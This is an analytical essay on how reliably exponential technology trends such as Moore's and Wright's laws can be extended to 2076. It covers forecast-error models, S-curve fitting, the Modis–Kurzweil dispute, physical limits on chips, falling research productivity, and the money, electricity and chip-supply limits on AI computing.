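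Moore's law has a good record. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and used it to forecast the counts through 2018. All the later counts fell within the forecast's margin of error. Doubling every two years for 48 years means multiplying by about 17 million, so this is a very long run of exponential growth, but the forecast covered only the last four years of it.

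Researchers now often use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In symbols,

p = p₀e^(μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years and μ (mu) is the rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. A μ of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. If x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, then

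p = Bx^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative output. If w is 0.32, that percentage is 20: the 2,000th aeroplane costs 80 per cent as much as the 1,000th, and the 4,000th costs 64 per cent as much. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well.

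Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law they stop falling if people stop building. Past data can rarely distinguish the two laws, because cumulative production has often grown exponentially too. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if it grows at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially at a rate of w × g. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10 per cent a year while production doubled roughly every three years, which is equivalent to a fall of about 27 per cent per doubling. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked Sahal's idea against 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to those his formula predicts.

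The difference matters more over fifty years. If a product's cost falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, making it a thousand times cheaper takes 31 doublings, which means manufacturing about two billion times as many units as had been made at the start. That may be possible for transistors, since billions fit on one chip, but it is hard to imagine for aeroplanes or surgical operations. If Wright was right, anyone who extends a cost curve to 2076 is therefore also assuming that demand will grow enough to keep production doubling.

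### How much the rates differ

Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential improvement in many technologies, including beer production and offshore gas pipelines. Computers are unusual mainly in how fast they improve. These findings suggest that Bill Gates, whom the paper quotes, was only half right when he said that exponential improvement is rare and that computers have spoiled and confused people.

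Farmer and Lafond measured the yearly change in cost, after inflation, for 66 technologies. This is a selection, with their figures converted to percentages:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
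| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |

A technology whose cost fell at the transistor's rate for fifty years would become about 70 billion times cheaper. At the car's rate it would become 55 times cheaper, and at milk's rate less than three times cheaper. Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement.

The costs of technologies introduced at about the same time can also move in opposite directions. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on the Vanguard I satellite. Since then the cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen, by a factor of two or three, while solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. For decades, experts underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three. The price of coal has fluctuated for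 150 years with no long-term trend, and Farmer and Lafond remark that coal costs about as much, after inflation, as it did in 1890.

These 66 are the technologies for which somebody happened to publish figures. In 2021, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee used patents to cover the rest. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that an earlier MIT study had measured improvement directly in 30 fields, but those fields accounted for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Singh and his colleagues sorted 97 per cent of the patent system into 1,757 fields. They then used how central each field's patents were in the network of citations between patents to estimate how fast the field was improving.

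The estimated rates of improvement run from 2 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216 per cent a year, for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80 per cent of the fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year. Those that improve faster than integrated circuits mostly involve software and algorithms. Fields with many patents were not much more likely to improve quickly, so heavy investment doesn't reliably produce rapid improvement.

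A rate below 25 per cent may still be impressive. At 25 per cent a year, performance would rise about 70,000-fold in fifty years, and at 10 per cent it would rise 117-fold. But the rates are statistical estimates of current improvement, and they don't indicate how long it will continue.

Singh also pointed out that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in some large fields, such as software and clinical medicine. These two fields matter most for a posthuman transition, software for machine minds and medicine for longer lives. The only biological technology in Farmer and Lafond's table is DNA sequencing, and its curve shows the price of reading a genome. Slowing ageing has no comparable curve that anyone could extend to 2076.

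### Which curve to extend

Kurzweil's argument starts from the fastest curves. The doubling time in his computing series fell from three years to one during the twentieth century, and he later plotted communications and biotechnology too. Bostrom notes that these curves typically had doubling times of a couple of years. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but Fisher and Severini explain that he expects each new technology's S-curve to rise more steeply than the last, so that the whole series keeps growing exponentially.

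Kurzweil was right that progress in computing sped up. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond both cite studies in which information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods. This is good evidence that a succession of technologies can sustain a trend for a century, but it also makes long projections less reliable. Someone in 1950 who extended the doubling time of three years for half a century would have predicted an improvement of about 100,000 times by 2000. By Kurzweil's figures, the true improvement was at least 300 times greater. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less, which is the length of projection needed to reach 2076.

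Even within computer hardware, exponential trends can lead to very different forecasts depending on what is measured. If speed per dollar had kept doubling every year after 2001, it would have increased by a factor of about 34 million by 2026. At the 42 per cent a year that Magee gives for integrated circuits, the increase over the same 25 years would be a factor of about 6,400.

Choosing between fields is harder still, which is why Bostrom objected to relying on hand-picked ones. Anyone who searches hundreds of fields for the fastest-growing ones will find some, but their growth is little evidence of how the others are doing. Bostrom's preferred index, world output, includes the slow fields too. It rose about 38-fold over the twentieth century, much faster than before the Industrial Revolution, and output per person rose almost tenfold. The world remained in a human condition after that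 growth, so another fifty years of it would not be enough for a posthuman transition unless it included something special.

World output is an imperfect index of technological progress because it values things at their prices. When computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, each calculation counts for a thousand times less. A technology could change human life completely and still make up only a small share of spending. Defenders of Kurzweil can fairly say that economic growth would understate a breakthrough in machine intelligence until its effects had spread widely.

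But slow technologies still matter, because fast ones usually depend on them. Farmer and Lafond's discussion of coal-fired electricity illustrates this. Fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost, and the price of coal has no downward trend. Even if engineers could build and run power stations for nothing, electricity from coal would become only 60 per cent cheaper, unless they also burned less coal per unit. Similarly, a laboratory developing a drug against ageing can buy cheaper computing every year, but it still has to wait for the people in its trials to grow older.

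Bostrom also objects that if technological progress is exponential, it must be vastly faster now than it was long ago, and he doubts that this is clear. He cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in human history. That decade brought the first public power stations, the petrol-driven car and the modern method of making aluminium. Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade implies that the first decade of this century was about 4,000 times as innovative as the 1880s. Very few people comparing inventions from the two decades would reach that figure.

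Smil also describes the past six generations as the most rapid period of change in recorded history. His ranking is a historian's judgement, because there is no agreed unit of innovation. He and Kurzweil could both be right about what they measure, since calculations per dollar can double every year while the number of inventions that transform daily life stays the same from one decade to the next.

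### Testing the curves on old data

The best way to find out how far to trust a technology's curve is a hindcast, which involves fitting the curve using only the data available in some earlier year and comparing the forecast with what happened.

Nagy and colleagues did this with 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other areas, each with 10 to 39 years of data on both cost and production. They tested six formulas, including Moore's law, Wright's law and Goddard's law, which attributes falling costs to the scale of annual production. For every technology, they made forecasts from each possible starting year to each later year. They measured errors as ratios, so predicting twice the true cost counted as much as predicting half of it.

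Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short range, which suggests that experience matters as well as factory size. The economist William Nordhaus's formula, which combines Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A more complicated formula can fit the noise in past data more closely and so predict the future less well.

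Accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the two laws. Checking one law against the other doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law produces a large error, the other usually produces a similar error in the same direction.

Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data on solar power from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents based on the typical error. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The central forecast was two-thirds lower for 2030 than for 2020, but the top of the range was almost the same.

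Forecasts can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, some made by experts and others based on Moore's and Wright's laws. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### How the errors grow

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and assumed that each year's departure from the line was temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a different model, called a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

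yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

K, the typical size of the shocks, measures how volatile the technology is. A K of 0.1 means that costs typically end the year about 10 per cent above or below where the drift alone would have taken them.

The two models treat setbacks differently. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive than expected, the straight-line model predicts that the price will soon return to the old line. The random walk predicts that it will resume falling at the usual rate from the higher price, so the setback is permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

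Suppose that a forecaster estimates μ from m years of past changes and then forecasts τ (tau) years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will occur, and because they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The estimate of μ will also be slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster applies the same mistaken rate in every future year, the variance of the resulting error is K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

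variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The part of the expected squared forecast error that comes from misestimating the rate of improvement grows with the square of how far ahead the forecast extends. It becomes the larger part once the forecast extends over a longer period than the data cover.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond excluded the 13 technologies without significant improvement and made forecasts for the other 53. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many as possible, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were on average about twice as large as it implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are not fully independent, because a bad year makes another bad year more likely. When they allowed for this correlation,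 the model matched the errors well across all 20 years.

This simple model uses no information about silicon or polyester, yet it gives a realistic idea of how wrong a forecast is likely to be. For example, Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data on solar modules to calculate a chance of about 5 per cent that the modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

### A fifty-year example

Consider a technology whose performance per dollar doubles every two years. In fifty years it doubles 25 times, a gain of 2²⁵, or about 34 million times. Suppose that a forecaster has 20 years of data and that K is 0.1. Then τ is 50, m is 20, and the variance is

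0.1² × (50 + 50²/20) = 0.01 × 175 = 1.75

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.32. Because the model uses logarithms, an error of one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.32, or about 3.8. Forecast errors would exceed two standard deviations, a factor of 14, only about one time in twenty. Within that range, the gain would lie between about 2.4 million and 470 million times.

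An error of a factor of 14 makes little difference here, because it amounts to fewer than four doublings out of 25, or about eight years of progress. On these figures, the case for relying on exponential trends is strong, since even an unlucky outcome leaves the technology millions of times better.

However, a K of 0.1 is too low for a technology that improves so quickly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, values near 0.1 belong to products like polyester fibre and titanium, whose costs fall by roughly a tenth each year. The figure for transistors is 0.24, for hard disks 0.32 and for computer memory 0.38. Faster technologies are generally more volatile, and the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to all 53 gives a K of about 0.28 for one that doubles every two years. The correlation between shocks widens the range further:

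| Assumptions | Standard deviation | Gain in fifty years, within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1, independent shocks | 1.32 | 2.4 million to 470 million times |
| K = 0.28, independent shocks | 3.70 | 20,000 to 55 billion times |
| K = 0.28, correlated shocks | 5.04 | 1,400 to 800 billion times |

The bottom row uses the degree of correlation that best matched Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Its lower limit is a 1,400-fold improvement, which the central forecast reaches after only 21 years. So a technology could be about thirty years behind schedule in 2076, or equally thirty years ahead, without either being very unlikely under the model. If a posthuman transition needed only a thousandfold gain in computing, even the lower limit would be enough. If it needed a millionfold gain, the central forecast would reach that in 2066, but the range would include many futures in which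 computing had not improved that much by 2076.

A longer record helps, since having 50 years of data instead of 20 reduces the formula's term in brackets from 175 to 100. But it helps only if the rate of improvement has stayed the same throughout, and the record for computing suggests that it has not.

There is also very little evidence about how the model performs fifty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond say that their results hardly change when they include forecasts beyond 20 years. But testing a fifty-year forecast with their method requires 56 years of data, and only one of their 53 technologies, milk production in the United States, has that much.

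Two other features of the tests probably make the curves look slightly more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, so they excluded some whose early progress didn't last. A forecaster in 2026 can't know which technologies to exclude for that reason. The forecasts also showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, where there were fewer data, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

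### When the trend itself changes

The formula allows for random shocks and for a mistaken estimate of the rate, but it assumes a single underlying rate that stays the same for the whole fifty years. Real trends sometimes change. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several such breaks in their data but argue that they are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, and their hindcasts support this for periods of up to 20 years.

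Over fifty years, a single lasting change in the rate of improvement can matter more than all the ordinary shocks. Suppose the technology in the example doubles every two years until 2046 and every four years after that. By 2076 it will have improved about 185,000 times instead of 34 million. If it stops improving in 2046, it will have improved only 1,024 times. Both results are far below the range of 2.4 million to 470 million that the formula gives when K is 0.1. Rising research effort and physical limits are reasons to expect such a slowdown in computer chips, while a new kind of hardware could speed up improvement, but the formula doesn't give the probability of either change.

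Growth in the use of a technology is harder to extrapolate than its cost. Farmer and Lafond's preliminary work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. In 2015 they noted that if solar power simply kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. Solar panels produced only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its total energy, even though their cost had continued to fall. A posthuman transition requires billions of people to use the new technologies, or machines to spread on a similar scale, so it also depends on this less predictable growth.

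The top speed of human travel shows how extending a curve can mislead. Mid-century futurists, working when futurology was getting started, plotted this speed and projected it forward, as the American rocket engineer and science writer G. Harry Stine did in 1961. In 1947 Chuck Yeager became the first pilot to break the sound barrier in level flight, at about 1,100 kilometres per hour. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 28,000 kilometres per hour. Top speed had doubled roughly every three years between the two flights, and at that rate people would have reached the speed of light before 2010.

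The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 kilometres per hour returning from the Moon in 1969, and nobody has travelled appreciably faster in the 57 years since. Until then, the history of speed looked much like Kurzweil's history of computing. Trains overtook horses, aeroplanes overtook trains, and rockets overtook aeroplanes, each as the one before approached its limits. A forecaster in 1961 could have cited that succession as a reason to expect another vehicle after the rocket. The speed of light ruled out the most extreme projections, but it did not prevent people from travelling faster than 39,900 kilometres per hour. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe flew past the Sun at almost 700,000 kilometres per hour in 2024.

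## Why exponential growth slows

In a 2001 exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil argued that transport has stopped getting faster because communication technologies now meet many of the needs that people once travelled for. If he is right, a technology can stop improving long before it reaches a physical limit, because people no longer want more of it. Physical limits, harder research and shortages of money or energy can also stop improvement. Whatever the cause, growth may look exponential until the slowdown is well under way.

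### What early data can show

In the logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, K is the ceiling (not the volatility that Farmer and Lafond call K). The solution is

X = K / (1 + Ae^(−rKt))

where A depends on the starting level. Early on, the term with A is far larger than 1, so X stays very close to the exponential

E = (K/A)e^(rKt)

Writing X in terms of E gives X = KE/(K + E). Dividing by E then gives

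X/E = K/(K + E) = 1 − X/K

So the logistic curve falls short of its early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential. The growth rate falls in the same proportion. For a technology that at first doubles every two years, the numbers are:

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Yearly growth at that point | Years left until 90% of the ceiling |
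|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 41% | 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 37% | 13 |
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 6 |

A gap of 10 per cent between a technology's progress and its exponential trend is easy to miss because ordinary yearly fluctuations can be larger. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs typically end a year about a quarter above or below where the trend would have put them. By the time the gap is that large, the technology has reached about a fifth of its ceiling and can double only about twice more.

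Fitting a logistic curve instead of an exponential does not reliably show where growth will level off. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it naive to assume that early growth will stay exponential, and only "slightly less naive" to try to estimate the ceiling from the same data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about whatever will eventually slow the growth. In their example, growth is perfectly exponential until halfway to the ceiling and only then slows. Two such curves that differ only in their ceilings, one ten times as high as the other, are identical until the lower one starts to bend, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart before then.

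The spread of new products can work like this example, contrived as it may sound. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if they behave differently from everyone else, we can't use their purchases to predict how many other people will buy.

Sandberg and colleagues also tested a true logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. In each of 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling from five slightly noisy points before the curve's midpoint. Their estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. These averages are close to the true value, but the researchers had specified in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, which nobody can do for computing or medicine.

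Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty more systematically, with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling is uncertain by less than 20 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. But a technology halfway to its ceiling has only one doubling left, so the method becomes dependable when little growth remains to forecast.

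Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low after ten years. The review *Forecasting* (2020) repeats the warning and recommends the same remedy. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. They describe a study from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

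### Modis's case against Kurzweil

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves by 2007. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) argues that all natural growth is logistic, meaning that it depends on both what has already grown and the room that remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. On this view, exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve.

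From this he tries to calculate how much growth is left. He thinks most people would notice when the two curves differ by 15 per cent. That happens at about 13 per cent of the ceiling, so the ceiling is then about seven times the present level. The calculation applies only to a curve that has visibly begun to bend. A trend that still looks exponential might be at 10 per cent of its ceiling or at a millionth of it.

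Modis fills the gap with a rule of thumb that a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth cannot have a serious impact on society. If so, any technology that already has a serious impact can grow to at most about ten times its current level. Computers are a counterexample. They were already running banks and airline bookings in 1989, when Intel's newest processor had 1.2 million transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 77,000 times as many.

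He also fitted S-curves to several trends, some of them taken from Kurzweil's own book. Enough time has now passed to check them:

| Trend | What Modis expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US oil | Total output to date is past the midpoint of its S-curve, so yearly output keeps falling | Yearly output more than doubled between 2011 and 2024 |
| Transistors per processor | Less than 8 times the 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About 30 times Intel's largest 2012 chip by 2023 (M3 Max) |
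| US economy | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | Average growth of about 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, up from 1.8% in the previous twelve years |
| US internet users | A ceiling of 72% of the population, already reached | More than 90% |
| AIDS as a share of US deaths | A ceiling of 2.3% in the 1990s, from data up to 1988 | Levelled off near there by 1995, then fell |

The AIDS forecast succeeded at a time when others were predicting catastrophe. The other four were all too low, which is the error Modis himself had warned about. The oil forecast was based on a curve fitted to a century of conventional drilling, so it did not account for American companies learning to extract oil from shale.

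Forecasts of world population depend heavily on which data are used. Modis fitted one S-curve to the years 1900 to 2009 and plotted it on a chart that extends to 2100 and ten billion people. Another, fitted to the years 0 to 2000, reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700. That ceiling would satisfy Bostrom's population criterion for a posthuman condition, although Modis is a critic of the singularity. He says growth had reached 23 per cent of the ceiling, and that the ceiling is uncertain by up to 75 per cent. But the population in 2000, roughly six billion, was about a third of one per cent of 1.75 trillion, so the true uncertainty must be far greater.

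The forecaster also chooses how to fit the data. Modis fitted Microsoft's revenue both quarter by quarter and as a running total. He says the forecasts differed dramatically, and that choosing between them takes "wise judgment". When a forecast fails, he tends to conclude that he was unlucky or that circumstances were not natural, which makes the supposed law of logistic growth hard to refute.

Sandberg and colleagues call the precision that comes from picking a convenient curve "spurious certainty". Fisher and Severini see disputes over the future of AI largely as disagreements about how technology changes through history, rather than about the technologies themselves. That description fits Modis and Kurzweil well. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis reads even the history of the cosmos as an S-curve, whereas Kurzweil sees acceleration.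 The logistic has an advantage as a default because no physical quantity can grow forever, but we can't infer from the existence of a ceiling whether computing will reach it before 2076.

### Stacked S-curves

In a reply that appears alongside Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil complains that Modis took the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and then used it against a thesis Kurzweil doesn't hold. Kurzweil argues that the law of accelerating returns concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so oil, population and economic output are irrelevant. So is the number of internet users, because the number of people doing anything must eventually level off. He rejects even transistors per chip as a measure, since they belong to a single paradigm. He argues that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar, which he says had risen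 for more than a century without slowing as one paradigm replaced another.

This answers most of Modis's examples, but it has to assume each time that a successor technology exists, will be ready before the old one stalls, and will soon offer more computing for the same money. Kurzweil accepted part of this in an earlier exchange, writing in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that anyone who extends an exponential has to make sure that the paradigms to support it "are available and will not saturate".

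He argues that successors will appear because they always have, in all four transitions between the five paradigms of computing. He adds that pressure to find a new paradigm rises as the limits of the old one become apparent. That pressure attracts money and talent, but it doesn't guarantee that a better paradigm exists. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), which models AI as a series of S-curves, attributes each new period of growth to a new theoretical breakthrough. The preceding curve does not show when the next breakthrough will come.

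Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, objects to stacking S-curves because slow periods separate them. He later estimated that the lull for microchips would last about 20 years. A technology that doubles every two years improves by a factor of about 34 million in fifty years, but by only about 33,000 if it pauses for twenty of them. Modis also objects that a series of S-curves may itself trace a larger S-curve, as he says happened with the discovery of the stable chemical elements and the building of Italy's railways. Kurzweil replies that computing has passed smoothly from one paradigm to the next. The record up to 2012, when he wrote, supports him, but it doesn't show how large the overall S-curve is.

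In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional computing to take over as the sixth paradigm. As of 2026, manufacturers routinely build memory chips in many layers, but the logic circuits that do the calculating still mostly lie in a single layer, partly because heat from the middle of a stack is hard to remove. The sixth paradigm has arrived in part, as an extension of the fifth, and it hasn't restored the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors, the kind of chip that now runs most AI. They found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, calculations per dollar would grow about a million times in fifty years, compared with 1,100 trillion times if they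 doubled every year.

Chips designed for the simpler arithmetic of AI have improved faster than this, and so has some software. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But one planning problem is weak evidence about software in general, and algorithms can only improve so far because every problem requires some minimum number of steps.

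### Physical limits

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster, at no cost in heat. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the electric charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension by 30 per cent and lower the voltage by the same fraction. The transistor then takes up half the area and can switch about 40 per cent more often, and its power falls to

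0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

of the old value. Half the power in half the area means that each square millimetre of the chip gets no hotter, even though it holds twice as many transistors running 40 per cent faster.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Reducing the voltage at which a transistor switches on by less than a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when it is off. If the voltage stays the same as transistors shrink, the power each one uses changes by a factor of 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (frequency) ≈ 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre.

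Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds nearly constant. Intel's processors went from 5 million cycles per second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 760-fold increase. More than twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reach only about 6 billion, and only in short bursts. Designers instead used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. This works very well for tasks that divide into many parallel parts, such as training neural networks. It helps much less with other tasks. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, adding processors can't make the program run more than ten times faster.

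Transistors are still shrinking in 2026, but slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, three years after the previous one. (The names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) TSMC advertised about 15 per cent more transistors in the same area, whereas Moore's law would have required almost three times as many. Chip designers have kept increasing the number of transistors per processor by other means. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in its predecessor, mostly because Nvidia joined two very large pieces of silicon into one processor. It can join more, but each additional piece uses more silicon and electricity, so this reduces the cost of computing much less than shrinking transistors did.

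Today's chips are much further from some absolute limits than from others. Kurzweil calculated from the physics of computation that computing, which had already improved trillions-fold, could improve trillions-fold again. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers only CMOS, the design of nearly all present-day chips, and estimates that its energy efficiency could improve by another factor of roughly 200. That is less than eight doublings, so at one doubling every two years, the improvement would end around 2040.

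The two estimates are compatible. Physics appears to leave plenty of room for better computers, while existing technology can sustain rapid efficiency gains for perhaps fifteen more years. Continued exponential growth would therefore require a replacement for the CMOS chip long before 2076. Researchers are working on several candidates, including chips that compute with light and circuits that recover some of the energy they use, but none yet competes with ordinary chips for general computing.

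### Research that gets harder

A trend can also slow far from any physical limit if each improvement takes more work than the last. Bostrom mentions this as an objection to the singularity: people make the easiest improvements first, and what remains is harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from an identity:

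growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise does not look like extra research. If the number of researchers rises while growth stays the same, research productivity must have fallen.

The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers by the end. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7 per cent a year. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled from 1960 to 2015. Research on better corn seed increased more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, yet yields grew no faster. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of clinical trials. Each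 cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. This decline followed a decade in which cancer research had become more productive. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues concluded that research effort must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

Chips kept improving exponentially, then, because the research effort grew exponentially too. If the number of researchers stayed constant, the figures for chips would correspond to a φ of about 0.8 in the formula X′ = gX^φ, so each doubling would take longer than the last. Starting from a doubling time of two years, chips would improve about 2,000-fold in fifty years instead of 34 million-fold. They would never reach a ceiling and would still improve every year through 2076. To keep up the old pace until then, the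 industry would need about thirty times as many researchers as it has now, or machines that can do their work.

Economists disagree about what these findings mean. Thomas Philippon, in *Additive Growth* (2022), argues that productivity in many countries has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If that is the normal pattern, a steady stream of equally valuable ideas will look like falling research productivity when growth is measured in percentages. This objection counters the claim that researchers have become less productive, but it also weakens the exponential argument, because linear progress falls further and further behind an exponential forecast.

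In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They examined 46 years of patents from American firms and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and that growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents. But if Fort and colleagues are right, more or better researchers alone would not restore growth.

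The medical figures also need careful interpretation, because cancer deaths depend on smoking and screening as well as treatment, and some trials begun before 2006 will have saved lives only later. Nobody has found a comparable way to measure the productivity of research on slowing ageing, which has yet to produce a treatment that clearly extends human life.

### Electricity, money and chips

Most of the growth in the computing used to train leading AI models has come from developers spending more to buy chips and run them for longer. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that this computing grew more than fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while the hardware's performance per dollar improved by only about 30 per cent a year. At a fourfold increase each year, training would use about a million times as much computing after ten years, but only about 14 times as much if developers stopped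 increasing their budgets and relied on better hardware alone.

Budgets cannot rise at the recent rate for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres, compared with a little over $400 billion in 2025. At 70 per cent growth a year, this spending would exceed the present annual output of the world economy in about ten years. Investors will presumably stop funding this growth well before then unless the spending brings in enough revenue, and even enormous revenue could only delay the slowdown.

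Electricity is a slower constraint. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use more than twice as much by 2030. If consumption kept growing at that pace, by about 2055 data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. Supplying individual sites is a more immediate problem. The largest AI data centres of 2026 each draw around a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A developer can put up the buildings in a year or two, but often has to wait longer for a grid connection or a gas turbine.

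Chip supply depends on a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and three firms make almost all the fast memory they need. As the memory makers gave priority to AI in late 2025 and early 2026, ordinary computer memory became scarce and its contract price more than doubled. This reversed, at least for a time, one of the steepest cost declines in Farmer and Lafond's data. New factories will relieve the shortage, but each takes several years to build.

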